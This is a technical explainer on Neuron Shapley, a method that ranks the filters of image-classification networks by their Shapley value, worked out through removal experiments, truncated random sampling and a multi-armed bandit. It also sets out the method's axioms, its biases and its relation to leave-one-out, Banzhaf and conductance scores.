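# Neuron Shapley: using Shapley values and bandit search to find a network's most critical units

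## Filters, removal experiments and the Shapley value

Neuron Shapley scores the internal parts of a trained neural network by how much each contributes to the network's performance. Ghorbani and Zou (2020) introduced it in *Neuron Shapley* for networks that classify images. The method applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members, to a network's filters, treating each filter as a member of the group. Its main use is to find the few filters on which a network depends most. When Ghorbani and Zou disabled the 30 highest-scoring filters of a network with more than 17,000, accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

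### What a filter is

A convolutional neural network passes an image through a stack of layers, most of which consist of filters. A filter is a small block of weights learned in training. It slides over the image, and at each position the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath them, adds up the products and a constant, and records the result. The results form a grid, which the University of Minnesota's *Lecture 7 Convolutional Neural Networks* calls an "activation map". A layer with k filters produces k such grids, or channels, and each filter in the next layer extends across all k, as MIT's *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of lecture notes, explains. Each filter's output is therefore an input to every filter in the next layer, and through them it affects the rest of the network.

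*SqueezeNet* (Iandola, Han and colleagues, 2016) introduced a compact network of the same name, designed to save memory. The network has 2,976 filters, not counting the final layer, where each filter corresponds to one of the output classes. The first layer has 96 filters. Each covers a patch of 7 by 7 pixels in three colour channels, so it has 147 weights and one constant, and it produces a grid of 111 by 111 values. The remaining filters are in eight modules, with 144 in the first and 576 in the last. Ghorbani and Zou trained a SqueezeNet to detect gender from photographs of faces. Their larger test case was Inception-v3, a network for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It has 17,216 filters before its output layer.

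Ghorbani and Zou call each filter a "neuron", which gives the method its name. In older and smaller networks, a neuron outputs a single number, while a filter outputs a grid of numbers. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Neuron Shapley* (2020) found the interchangeable use of the two words confusing. "Filter" is the safer word here, and "unit" is the general term for anything a method scores or removes.

### Removing a filter

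To find out what a filter contributes, an experimenter can remove it and measure how much the network's performance drops. Removing, or ablating, a filter means replacing its output with a constant, such as the average output that Ghorbani and Zou use, and leaving the weights elsewhere in the network unchanged. The experimenter then runs test images through the network and records a score V, for example the share of images it classifies correctly. A coalition S is the set of filters left working, and V(S) is the network's score when all other filters are removed.

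The remaining weights stay fixed after the removal, without retraining, so the experiment shows which units the network relies on as it stands. Researchers who prune networks (delete units to make them smaller) usually retrain what is left, and the surviving units can then take over the work of the lost ones. Pruning with retraining therefore shows which units a network could learn to do without.

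*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) sorts 26 existing explanation methods by three choices: how they remove input features, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarise each feature's influence. The same scheme applies to filters. The third choice matters here because two methods can remove filters in the same way and measure the same accuracy, yet rank the filters differently because they summarise the measurements differently.

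### Rankings that ignore interactions

The rankings that need the least computation involve no removal. One scores a unit by the size of its weights, on the argument that small weights lead to small outputs, which have little influence. Another scores it by how strongly or how often it is active. *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2020) describes a four-unit network on which both fail. The network computes the larger of two numbers between 0 and 10. One unit responds to their sum, two respond to their difference (one when the first number is larger, the other when the second is), and the fourth is connected to the output with a weight of zero. The fourth unit therefore cannot affect the output, but both measures give it some importance because it has incoming weights and becomes active. Neither measure accounts for what happens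 after the unit's layer. Scores based on gradients, the rates at which the error changes as a unit's activation changes, do account for the later layers, but they also fail on this network. It makes no errors, so the gradients are zero, and units that the task needs get a score of zero.

The obvious remedy is to remove each unit in turn from the intact network and record the drop in V, called the leave-one-out score. This score captures the unit's effect on the final output and needs only one extra measurement per unit, but it tests each unit only when all the others are working. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) describes two units that play the same critical role in a prediction when only one of them is necessary. Removing either one changes nothing because the other remains, so both score zero.

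Neuroscientists met the same difficulty earlier. They had long inferred what a brain region does from the effect of damaging it, but Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) concluded in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* that single lesions are inadequate for deciphering even simple neuronal systems. They instead analysed many lesions in combination, which raises the question of how to turn measurements on different combinations into one number per unit.

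### Cooperative games and the Shapley value

Game theory has a standard answer. A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a function that gives the worth of every coalition, every subset of players who might work together. The marginal contribution of a player to a coalition is the change in worth when that player joins. Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 that each player's share should be a particular average of these marginal contributions, and proved that no other division satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. With filters as players and the network's score V as the worth, the Shapley value of filter i is

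φ(i) = Σ over all S without i of ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) )

where |S| is the number of filters in S. The weight looks arbitrary until one thinks of the filters as joining the network one at a time, in random order. There are n! possible orders. In |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of them the filters that come before i are exactly those in S, since the earlier filters can appear in |S|! arrangements and the later ones in (n − |S| − 1)!. The weight is thus the probability that filter i finds exactly the coalition S in place when it joins. This gives a second and equivalent form:

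φ(i) = (1 / n!) × Σ over all orders of ( V(P ∪ {i}) − V(P) )

where P is the set of filters that come before i in the order. The first form averages over coalitions and the second over orders. The second is the more useful in practice, because a computer can draw random orders and average over those.

The leave-one-out score is the term in this average for the case where filter i joins last. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that this term has a weight of 1/n, which is 1/17,216 in Inception-v3. The rest of a filter's Shapley value comes from networks in which other filters are missing too.

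### A game with three filters

Suppose a network has three filters, A, B and C, and sorts images into ten equally common classes. With no filters working, its accuracy is at chance, so V(none) = 0.10. Filter A alone gives V(A) = 0.40. Filters B and C don't improve accuracy without A, so V(B), V(C) and V(BC) are all 0.10. Adding either one to A gives V(AB) = V(AC) = 0.60, and the whole network reaches V(ABC) = 0.90. The three filters can be added in six orders, and each row below shows how much each filter adds to V in one of those orders.

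| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| A, C, B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| B, A, C | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| B, C, A | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0.133 |

The coalition form gives the same result. For A, the empty coalition and the coalition BC each have weight 1/3, while B alone and C alone each have weight 1/6. A's value is therefore 0.30/3 + 0.50/6 + 0.50/6 + 0.80/3 = 0.533.

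Every row of the table adds up to 0.80, because every order starts at a score of 0.10 and ends at 0.90. The averages therefore add up to 0.80 as well. Shapley values always add up to the full network's score minus the score with every filter removed. Textbook games set the worth of the empty coalition to zero, so the values add up to the worth of the whole group. Here the starting score has to be subtracted, because a network with every filter removed can still guess.

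Leave-one-out gives A a score of 0.80, because removing it from the full network lowers V from 0.90 to 0.10. B and C score 0.30 each, because removing either one lowers V to 0.60. These three scores add up to 1.40, more than the 0.80 to be divided, because leave-one-out credits each joint gain in full to every filter that it needs. Of the 0.80, A adds 0.30 alone, A and B together add a further 0.20, A and C together add another 0.20, and the last 0.10 appears only when all three work. The Shapley value splits each joint gain equally among the filters it needs, which gives A 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.033 and gives B and C 0.10 + 0.033 each. Ghorbani and Zou's proof that the Shapley value is unique relies on the same kind of decomposition.

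In this game both methods rank A first and tie B with C, so an experimenter who only wanted the most important filter could use the simpler leave-one-out score. The rankings can differ when filters are redundant. Suppose two filters can each do the whole job, so that V is 0.10 with neither and 0.90 with one or both. Each has a leave-one-out score of zero and a Shapley value of 0.40. A third filter that always added 0.02 would outrank both on leave-one-out. Leave-one-out still correctly measures the effect of losing one filter, which is what someone who wants to delete a single filter safely needs to know.

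*Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2024) compares several rankings on a layer small enough to compute exact Shapley values. The ranking by exact values comes closest to an "oracle" ranking, the reference for the best pruning, but leave-one-out is still workable when computing time is short.

The Shapley value can also miss a unit's role, because it too reduces many measurements to one number. Ghorbani and Zou mention two neurons that help when both are present or both absent and do harm when only one is present. If the two good cases have the same score, the first neuron to join lowers V and the second raises it by the same amount. Each neuron's average is then exactly zero, although removing either one from the full network would damage it. A NeurIPS reviewer made the general point that a value of zero does not prove that a unit has no role, even though a unit that never changes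 the score always gets zero. Accuracy sometimes rises when a unit is removed, and a unit that does more harm than good on average has a negative value.

### Earlier work on small networks

Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues treated the units of a network as players before Ghorbani and Zou did. Their *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (2004) applied the Shapley value to data from multiple lesions to locate functions in both kinds of network. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006), from the same group, extended the method to simulated foraging agents whose controllers had up to 100 neural elements.

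*Optimizing neural network topology using Shapley value* (Leon, 2014) prunes a network by deleting the units with the lowest Shapley values, then adjusts the remaining network with an evolutionary search. Leon's networks solved their test problems with at most four hidden neurons, according to *Analysing Neural Network Topologies* (Stier, Gianini and colleagues, 2019). Stier and colleagues started with 40 hidden neurons in a network that classifies handwritten digits. They estimated each neuron's value by sampling, deleted the lowest-valued neurons, retrained briefly and repeated. With the right settings, the network stayed above 90% accuracy with about seven hidden neurons left.

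Stier and colleagues found that deleting neurons by Shapley value beat deleting them by weight size or at random, but only once fewer than about twelve neurons remained. Above that number, nearly all the pruning rules performed alike. They attributed this to spare capacity, which let the surviving neurons take over from the lost ones during retraining. The result is evidence against using weight size as a guide to importance, but it is weaker evidence about how a network behaves without retraining.

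Ghorbani and Zou scored thousands of filters across all layers in one game, whereas Stier and colleagues had scored the neurons of a single layer. They kept the weights fixed throughout and let V be any measurement on the network, such as its accuracy on one class or the success rate of an attack against it. A new sampling algorithm, Truncated Multi Armed Bandit Shapley (TMAB-Shapley), made this computationally feasible. One NeurIPS reviewer considered the bandit component the paper's major contribution, because Leon had already ranked neurons by Shapley value, as had Stier and colleagues. Ghorbani and Zou believed they were the first to use a bandit for this purpose, though another reviewer pointed to an earlier document with a similar approach. Researchers have continued to score neurons this way. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026), for instance, ranks neurons to choose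 among them when a network's capacity is limited.

### The multi-armed bandit

An exact calculation needs the score of every coalition. Three filters have eight coalitions, but 17,216 filters have 2 to the power 17,216, a number with 5,183 digits. Ancona and colleagues put the practical limit for exact values at 15 to 20 units. Larger sets require sampling, and a sampling method has to decide how to allocate its samples.

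Statisticians study this question as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Each arm gives random rewards with a fixed average, which the player can learn about only by pulling the arm. Here, the player wants to identify the k arms with the highest averages and does not need the exact averages of the others. Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier, in *Identifying Top-k Players in Cooperative Games via Shapley Bandits*, distinguish two forms of the task. The player either makes the best guess possible with a fixed number of pulls, or reaches a set level of confidence with as few pulls as possible. They also link the problem to the Shapley value. Each filter is an arm, a pull measures the filter's marginal contribution to one randomly drawn coalition, and the arm's average reward is the filter's Shapley value. In the three-filter game, pulling arm B returns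 0 half of the time, 0.20 one time in six and 0.30 one time in three, which averages 0.133. A sensible player soon stops pulling arms that are clearly inside or outside the top k, and uses the remaining pulls on those near the boundary.

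## Turning a trained network into a cooperative game

Shapley values are defined for cooperative games, so an experimenter first has to turn the trained network into one by choosing the players, the score, and what it means for a player to be absent. A filter's Shapley value can depend on these choices.

### The players and the score

Ghorbani and Zou put the filters of all layers into a single game. Their script for Inception-v3, *cb_run.py*, collects every convolutional filter except those in the final classification layer and in an auxiliary classifier used only for training. By default, each filter is a separate player, but the script can also treat a group of filters as one player and split the group's marginal contribution equally among its members.

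An alternative to a single game is a separate game for each layer, which treats that layer's filters as inputs to the rest of the network. Existing methods for scoring input features could then score filters. In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, Ghorbani and Zou agreed but objected that these scores capture only interactions within a layer. Suppose accuracy is 0.90 when one early filter and one later filter both work, and 0.10 otherwise. In layer-by-layer games, each filter gets 0.80 because the other layer is always intact. In a single game, each gets 0.40 because the first filter to join adds nothing, the second adds 0.80, and each joins first in half of the orderings.

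The method treats the score V as a black box that takes a network and returns a number, so V does not need a gradient. V can therefore be accuracy, which has no useful gradient because a very small change in a filter's output usually leaves every classification unchanged. *cb_run.py* offers accuracy and three other scores: the average log probability of the correct class, the accuracy of a yes-or-no decision about one class, and the average raw output for a class.

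### What a removed filter outputs

Ghorbani and Zou replace a removed filter's output with its mean over a set of validation images, which are kept out of training. This constant carries no information about the current image, but it keeps the average signal to the next layer the same. Replacing the output with zeros would shift that average. They rule out retraining because even a light version for every coalition would take too much computation.

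The released code produces a constant in a different way, through batch normalisation. This is a step after each convolution that rescales a filter's raw output using statistics stored during training:

output = (raw output − stored mean) / √(stored variance + 0.001) + beta

Beta is an offset that the network learns for each filter. TensorFlow's *tf.contrib.layers.batch_norm* can also multiply by a learned factor, gamma, but leaves it out by default, and *inception.py*, the file that defines the network, keeps that default. A function called a ReLU then replaces negative values with zero. To remove a filter, *cb_run.py* overwrites three of its four stored quantities:

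| Stored quantity | Working filter | Removed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | learned values | 0 |
| Stored mean | average raw output in training | 0 |
| Stored variance | variance of the raw output in training | 1 |
| Beta | learned offset | unchanged |

With zero weights, the raw output is zero for every image, so the formula gives 0/√1.001 + beta = beta. The next layer receives beta everywhere, or zero if beta is negative.

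Beta is close to a different mean from the one in the paper. Subtracting the stored mean centres the filter's values near zero, so beta is roughly the filter's average output on the training images before the ReLU. After the ReLU, a constant beta and the filter's varying output can have different averages. For example, if a filter has a beta of 0 and its normalised output is −1 at half of the positions and +1 at the other half, the ReLU turns these values into 0 and 1. The working filter then passes on 0.5 on average, while the removed filter passes on 0. Replacing a varying output with beta can therefore lower the average signal to the next layer, and never raises it as long as beta matches the true mean. The next layer's filters still subtract the means stored for the intact network, so the errors may build up from layer to layer as more filters are removed. Ghorbani and Zou report no comparison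 between the two constants.

### Three axioms

Ghorbani and Zou justify the Shapley value by listing properties that a fair score should have:

- **Zero contribution.** A filter that never changes V, whichever coalition it joins, gets a value of zero. Their example is a neuron whose parameters are all zero.
- **Symmetry.** If adding filter i or filter j to any coalition without them gives the same score, the two get the same value.
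- **Additivity.** If V is the sum of two scores V₁ and V₂, each filter's value for V is the sum of its values for V₁ and V₂.

Ghorbani and Zou illustrate the use of additivity with a medical model used at several hospitals that aren't allowed to share their test data. Nobody can measure the model's overall performance directly, but each hospital can compute the filters' values on its own patients and report only those. If one hospital has 1,000 test patients and another has 3,000, overall accuracy is a quarter of the first hospital's accuracy plus three quarters of the second's. By additivity, a filter worth 0.04 at the first and 0.02 at the second is worth 0.01 + 0.015 = 0.025 overall.

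The pooled values describe one network only if all the hospitals use the same constants for removed filters. The constants would differ if each hospital took means over its own patients. Additivity also does not apply to scores that are not sums or weighted averages, such as the lowest accuracy at any hospital.

Accuracy is an average over images, so the same property lets *cb_run.py* save computation by drawing a new batch of up to 128 images from a pool of 25,000 for each random order. A filter's value averaged over many batches approaches its value for the whole pool.

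### The uniqueness proof and its fourth axiom

Ghorbani and Zou adapt Shapley's proof that only one formula meets the requirements. The proof begins with very simple games. For a set R of filters, let w_R be the game whose value is 1 when every filter in R is working and 0 otherwise. A filter outside R never affects the value, so by the zero-contribution requirement it gets nothing. The filters in R are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares. These shares must add up to 1, so each filter in R gets 1/|R|, where |R| is the number of filters in R.

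Any score V is a sum of these simple games, each multiplied by an amount c_R:

V(S) = Σ over all R of c_R × w_R(S)

c_R = Σ over all T contained in R of (−1)^(|R| − |T|) × V(T)

The amount c_R is what the filters in R add as a complete set beyond what smaller sets of them add. For two filters A and B, it is V(AB) − V(A) − V(B) + V(none). By additivity, a filter's value for V is the sum of its shares in the simple games, and its share is c_R/|R| for each R that contains it. Collecting the terms for each coalition then gives the weights in the Shapley formula.

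To get from equal amounts to 1/|R| each, we need a further axiom, efficiency, which requires the values to add up to the whole. Ghorbani and Zou do not list it, although they describe the task as dividing up the network's performance. In an earlier paper, *What is your data worth?* (2019), they scored training examples instead of filters. They listed the same three properties there and concluded that these determine the formula up to an arbitrary constant.

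The three properties allow many more scores than that. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes a family of scores, the semivalues, that satisfy all three. A semivalue averages a player's marginal contributions to coalitions, weighting each coalition only by its size. The Banzhaf index, for example, gives every coalition the same weight. Leave-one-out is also a semivalue and puts all the weight on the coalition of all the other players.

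The game with filters A, B and C from the introduction shows the difference. The table splits that game into simple games and lists what each member of R receives.

| Set R | Amount c_R | Shapley share | Banzhaf share | Leave-one-out share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A and B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A and C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A, B and C | 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
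| Total over all members | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.775 | 1.40 |

All three ways of sharing meet the three listed properties, but only the Shapley shares add up to 0.80. In 2019 Ghorbani and Zou rejected leave-one-out, saying it fails their conditions for a fair valuation. But leave-one-out satisfies all three conditions and fails only efficiency.

It is less clear whether efficiency matters for finding critical filters. According to *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026), researchers often regard it as redundant when they need only a ranking, and other semivalues often do better in practical tasks. But efficiency affects the ranking because it determines how much weight each coalition gets. Suppose two filters together add 0.10 only when both work, and five other filters together add 0.50 only when all five work. Each of the two has a Shapley value of 0.05, and each of the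 five has 0.10. Under the Banzhaf index, the two still get 0.05 each, but the five get 0.031 each and rank below them. Someone who wants to divide a score with nothing left over has a reason to prefer the Shapley ranking, but using it to find critical filters requires a different justification, such as evidence from removing them.

### What the values add up to

Ghorbani and Zou write that the Shapley values sum to V(N), the score of the full network. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* lists efficiency as an axiom but gives the same equation. Both omit V(∅), the score with every filter removed. The correct sum is V(N) − V(∅), as *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) states.

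A network with all its filters removed still has its final layer. That layer receives the same constants for every image, so the network always predicts the same class. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, that prediction is right for about 1 in 1,000 images, so V(∅) is small enough to ignore.

The face network's test images are split 60% to 40% between two classes, so a network that always gives the same answer is right 60% or 40% of the time. Ghorbani and Zou saw accuracy drop sharply from 60% to 40% as they removed filters, and attributed this to the imbalance. The intact network is 98% accurate, so the filters' values on this test set sum to 38 or 58 percentage points, depending on which answer the network gives once all its filters are removed. *cb_run.py* includes a base score for guessing, set at 1/1,000 for accuracy and 0.5 for yes-or-no decisions.

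The mistake does not affect the ranking. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) points out that subtracting V(∅) from every coalition's score leaves all marginal contributions unchanged. But the mistake does change a filter's share of the total. If the face network's values sum to 38 points, a filter worth 3.8 points accounts for 10% of what the filters add, whereas dividing by 98 would give about 4%.

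### What an average hides

A NeurIPS reviewer of Ghorbani and Zou's paper called the Shapley value a linearisation of the model, meaning that it gives each filter one fixed amount whatever the other filters are doing. In the three-filter game, filter A has a value of 0.533, so subtracting it from the full network's 0.90 predicts an accuracy of 0.367 without A. The actual accuracy is 0.10, because B and C are useless without A. When two filters can each do the whole job, the values overstate the damage instead. Each filter has a value of 0.40, yet removing one doesn't reduce accuracy. The sum of several filters' values therefore doesn't reliably predict the damage from removing them together.

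The reviewer's warning about values of zero follows from the same averaging, since gains in some coalitions can cancel losses in others. Gains and losses can also cancel across images. By additivity, a filter that helps the network recognize zebras exactly as much as it hinders it from recognizing police vans has a value of zero for accuracy on the two classes combined, if they are equally common. Two filters with equal values may also do unrelated work. Similarly, *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) notes that two training examples with the same value need not be interchangeable.

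Ghorbani and Zou called their formula one of the few methods that take interactions into account. Another reviewer replied that game theory has several, including the Banzhaf interaction index. For a pair of players, this index measures how much more they add together than separately, averaged over all coalitions of the other players. For B and C the difference is 0.10 when A is working and zero when it is not, so their index is 0.05. Such scores keep information that the Shapley value averages away, but Inception-v3 has about 148 million pairs of filters to score.

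### Neuron conductance

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) introduced conductance, the main alternative to Neuron Shapley, which measures a unit's importance without removing filters. The method gradually changes the input from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image. At each step, it multiplies the change in the unit's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. The sum over all steps is the unit's conductance for that image, and averaging over images gives a general ranking. The method needs gradients, so it cannot work directly with a score such as accuracy.

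One reviewer objected that conductance also satisfies zero contribution, symmetry and additivity, and asked what further properties Neuron Shapley has. The objection is at least partly right. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that a unit gets zero conductance if changing its value does not change the prediction. They also show a form of linearity, and conductance is additive across differentiable scores because gradients add. They do not list symmetry, and they say they have no proof of uniqueness. Ghorbani and Zou still state in the published paper that gradient-based scores fail to satisfy the fair-credit properties, without saying which.

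The methods differ more clearly in what their scores add up to. The conductances in any single hidden layer sum to the whole change in the network's output between the baseline and the real image, whereas Neuron Shapley divides one total among all layers. The uniqueness proof does not establish which method is better, because it covers only rules that calculate values from the coalition scores V(S), which conductance does not use.

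## Sampling random removal orders and stopping them early

A filter's Shapley value is an average over orders, so a random sample of orders is enough to estimate it. Castro, Gómez and Tejada described such a sampling method for the Shapley value and any other semivalue in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009). Ghorbani and Zou call the plain version MC-Shapley, short for Monte Carlo, the general name for estimation by random sampling. TMAB-Shapley adds two shortcuts to this procedure, truncation and the bandit rule.

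### One removal order, step by step

MC-Shapley starts from the intact network and takes it apart:

1. Draw a random batch of images and measure V with every filter working.
2. Shuffle the filters into a random order.
3. Remove the first filter, measure V again on the same images, and credit the drop to that filter.
4. Remove the next filter as well and credit it with the further drop. Continue until no filters are left.
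5. Repeat with a new batch and a new order, then average each filter's credits.

In the three-filter game from the introduction, suppose the shuffle gives the order B, A, C.

| Step | Filters still working | V | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B, C | 0.90 | |
| Remove B | A, C | 0.60 | B gets 0.30 |
| Remove A | C | 0.10 | A gets 0.50 |
| Remove C | none | 0.10 | C gets 0 |

Removing filters in the order B, A, C produces the same coalitions as adding them in the order C, A, B, so the credits match that row of the earlier table. Every order is as likely as its reverse, so removing filters gives the same average as adding them.

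Each measurement after the first gives one filter a new sample, so a single order provides one sample for every filter. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013) point out in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* that sharing orders this way does not weaken the error bound for any player. Each filter's samples still come from separate orders and are independent.

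*cb_run.py* uses the same batch of 128 images throughout an order. At Inception-v3's starting accuracy of 74%, changing the batch after every removal would typically move the measured accuracy by five or six percentage points through chance alone, far more than the effect of an ordinary filter. With the same images before and after, a filter's credit is the drop in the number of correctly classified images, divided by 128, so the smallest nonzero credit is about 0.8 percentage points.

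### How the error shrinks

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it doesn't tend to be too high or too low. All orders are equally likely, so the expected credit from a single random order is the average over all orders, which is the Shapley value. Drawing the images at random adds no bias either.

An unbiased estimate can still be far off. The order traced above gives B a credit of 0.30, while its Shapley value is 0.133. B's credits have a standard deviation of 0.137 across orders, so the typical error after averaging 100 orders is about 0.014. Reducing it tenfold, to 0.0014, takes 10,000 orders, a hundred times as many.

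How many orders are enough? According to Maleki and colleagues, Castro and colleagues answered this with the central limit theorem, under which the average of many samples approximately follows a bell curve. For B, that approach gives about 730 orders to be within 0.01 of the true value with 95% probability. Maleki and colleagues object that the theorem holds exactly only as the number of samples goes to infinity, and that with finitely many samples the approximation adds an error of unknown size. They offer two formulas that hold for any number of samples m:

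m ≥ σ² / (δ ε²)

m ≥ r² ln(2/δ) / (2 ε²)

Here ε is the error allowed and δ is the probability of exceeding it. The first formula, from Chebyshev's inequality, requires the variance σ² of the filter's contributions. The second, from Hoeffding's inequality, requires only their range r, the difference between the largest and the smallest. For B, the formulas give 3,778 and 1,660 orders, respectively.

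The objection matters little in practice for B, whose contributions take only three moderate values. It is more serious for a filter that contributes nothing in most orders and a great deal in a few, because a few hundred samples may include very few of the large contributions.

These guarantees take a lot of computation for a real network. Ghorbani and Zou set the error tolerance at 0.0001, a hundredth of a percentage point. If a filter's contributions have a range of 1, Hoeffding's formula then requires about 184 million orders for 95% confidence. They instead use a bound that accounts for the measured variance and needs far fewer orders.

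A large number of filters is less of an obstacle. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) gives a bound for the same sampling method that covers all n players at once:

error ≤ B √(2 ln(2n/δ) / M)

where M is the number of orders and B is the largest possible size of a contribution. (The full bound has another term, for errors in the score itself.) Since n appears only inside a logarithm, covering all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3 takes about 3.6 times as many orders as covering one filter. The cost of each order, however, grows in proportion to n.

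### Stopping an order when the network has failed

A complete removal order for Inception-v3 takes 17,217 measurements of V, or about 2.2 million passes of an image through the network, most of them after the network has already stopped working.

Ghorbani and Zou removed filters in 100 random orders and plotted the accuracy. Inception-v3's accuracy collapsed after it lost about 10% of its filters, or roughly 1,700, and SqueezeNet's collapsed after it lost about 20%, or roughly 600. After the collapse, removing more filters changes accuracy little. TMAB-Shapley therefore uses truncation, which means that when V falls below a performance threshold, the algorithm stops measuring and gives every remaining filter in that order a credit of zero.

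Stopping early comes from Data Shapley, Ghorbani and Zou's 2019 method for scoring training examples. That method starts with no data, adds examples one at a time and retrains the model after each addition. The added examples make less and less difference, so the algorithm stops once V is close to the score of a model trained on all the data. Ghorbani and Zou set the tolerance based on how much V varies by chance between resampled test sets. Data Shapley therefore skips contributions to nearly complete coalitions, whereas Neuron Shapley skips contributions to small coalitions, where too few filters remain for the network to work.

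Ghorbani and Zou estimate that stopping early makes the computation about ten times faster for Inception-v3, because the algorithm skips more than 90% of the filters in an order. The same reasoning gives only about a factor of five for SqueezeNet. Their main run on Inception-v3 used 3,000 orders, most of which ended before 1,500 filters had been removed. This required about 4.5 million measurements, compared with 52 million for 3,000 complete orders, and the bandit rule reduces the number further. They put the total at around 45 million forward passes, ten times the 4.5 million figure, and do not explain the difference. Counting every image in a batch separately would give 576 million.

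A NeurIPS reviewer of Ghorbani and Zou's paper found the claimed speed-up from truncation very unclear, because the TMAB-Shapley results already included truncation. The published paper still describes truncation as saving "another order of magnitude" beyond the bandit rule. The two savings can multiply, because truncation shortens each order and the bandit rule reduces the number of filters to measure in it. But the estimate for truncation is based on the removal curves, and the paper reports no timing of the same algorithm with and without truncation.

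The paper also gives two accuracy thresholds for Inception-v3, 20% in the appendix on implementation and 10% in the appendix on truncation. The implementation appendix sets the threshold for SqueezeNet at 60%. The released code supports the higher figure for Inception-v3, since *cb_run.py* uses 20 points above chance, or 20.1%. The published algorithm stops measuring after a single low score, but *cb_run.py* waits for six in a row, so it doesn't stop at a brief dip in accuracy that reverses when another filter is removed.

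Stratified sampling is another way to avoid wasting samples. Maleki and colleagues group the coalitions by size, sample each group separately and take more samples from the groups where contributions can vary more. *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling* (Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues, 2017) refines the 2009 method along similar lines. For Inception-v3, such a scheme would put few samples into small coalitions, where nearly all contributions are zero. But even one sample for every filter at every coalition size would require 296 million contributions. Truncation also concentrates the work on large coalitions, and it keeps the advantage of removal orders, in which each new measurement gives a contribution.

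### How truncation changes the values

Plain MC-Shapley is unbiased, but truncation introduces a bias that sampling more orders cannot remove. In the three-filter game, truncation changes nothing at a threshold of 0.20, because once V has fallen to 0.10, removing the remaining filters has no effect. With a threshold of 0.50, the algorithm also stops when only A is left, since V(A) is 0.40. This happens in two of the six orders, where A gets no credit instead of 0.30. Its value falls from 0.533 to 0.433, and the three values add up to 0.70 instead of 0.80.

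The same arithmetic applies to Inception-v3, although Ghorbani and Zou do not carry it out. A removal order starts at 74% accuracy and may stop just below 20%, in which case the filters share about 54 points and the last 20 are credited to none of them. The estimated values can therefore fall short of the total by up to 27%. A threshold of 10% would reduce this shortfall to at most 14%. If SqueezeNet ends at 40% accuracy on the face test set, a threshold of 60% can leave about a third of the total uncredited.

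*cb_aggregate.py*, the script that combines the orders, includes a zero in a filter's average for each order that stopped before reaching that filter. Some later algorithms discard these samples instead. Including the zeros is reasonable if the skipped contributions are close to zero, as the removal curves suggest for most of them. The exceptions are contributions made while accuracy falls from the threshold to chance.

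If stopping early cut every filter's value by 27%, the ranking would stay the same. It can change only if some filters lose a larger fraction of their value than others, as would a backup filter that matters only after many others have been removed. Filters near the boundary of the top 100 are the most likely to change places, because their values are close together.

In the Data Shapley paper, Ghorbani and Zou tested how truncation affects rankings, using synthetic datasets of 100 and 1,000 examples. They cut every order off at a fixed point, and measuring only the first 25% of each order gave a ranking that had a correlation of around 0.8 with the ranking from complete orders. They concluded that the bias can be negligible, but a correlation of 0.8 allows many examples to change rank. The test is also weak evidence about networks, because it skipped contributions to large coalitions, while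 Neuron Shapley skips contributions to small ones.

### What a filter's value measures

The removal curves also help to interpret the values themselves. In Inception-v3, a filter can earn credit only if it comes in roughly the first tenth of an order, before the network fails. It has about a one-in-ten chance of doing so, which gives

value ≈ 0.1 × average drop in V when the filter is among the first tenth removed

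A filter with a value of 0.4 percentage points therefore lowers accuracy by about 4 points, on average, when it is removed from a network that has lost less than a tenth of its filters. Exact Shapley values, computed without truncation, can be interpreted in nearly the same way, because removing a filter from a network that has already failed barely changes its accuracy.

Neuron Shapley is thus closer to leave-one-out than its definition suggests, because nearly all of a filter's value comes from networks with at most about 1,700 other filters missing. Removing a filter from one of these networks can still show its importance if its backup is already missing.

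The approximation also shows that each order provides little information. In 3,000 orders, a filter comes early enough to be measured about 300 times at most. Its credit each time is usually small, because the network loses the 95 images it classified correctly over some 1,700 removals, a net loss of one image for every 18 filters.

### Why the Banzhaf index would fail here

The Shapley formula gives each coalition size the same total weight, so about 10% of the weight falls on networks that keep at least 90% of their filters. The Banzhaf index gives every coalition the same weight, which is the same as keeping each of the other filters with probability one half.

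In Inception-v3, a coalition drawn this way would contain about 8,600 filters, and almost always between 8,400 and 8,800. The probability that it contains at least 90% of the network's filters is less than 1 in 10^2700. Random removal destroys the network long before half of its filters are gone, so a Banzhaf sampler would test almost only failed networks and give nearly every filter a score close to zero. This is a practical reason to prefer the Shapley weights, and it does not depend on the efficiency axiom.

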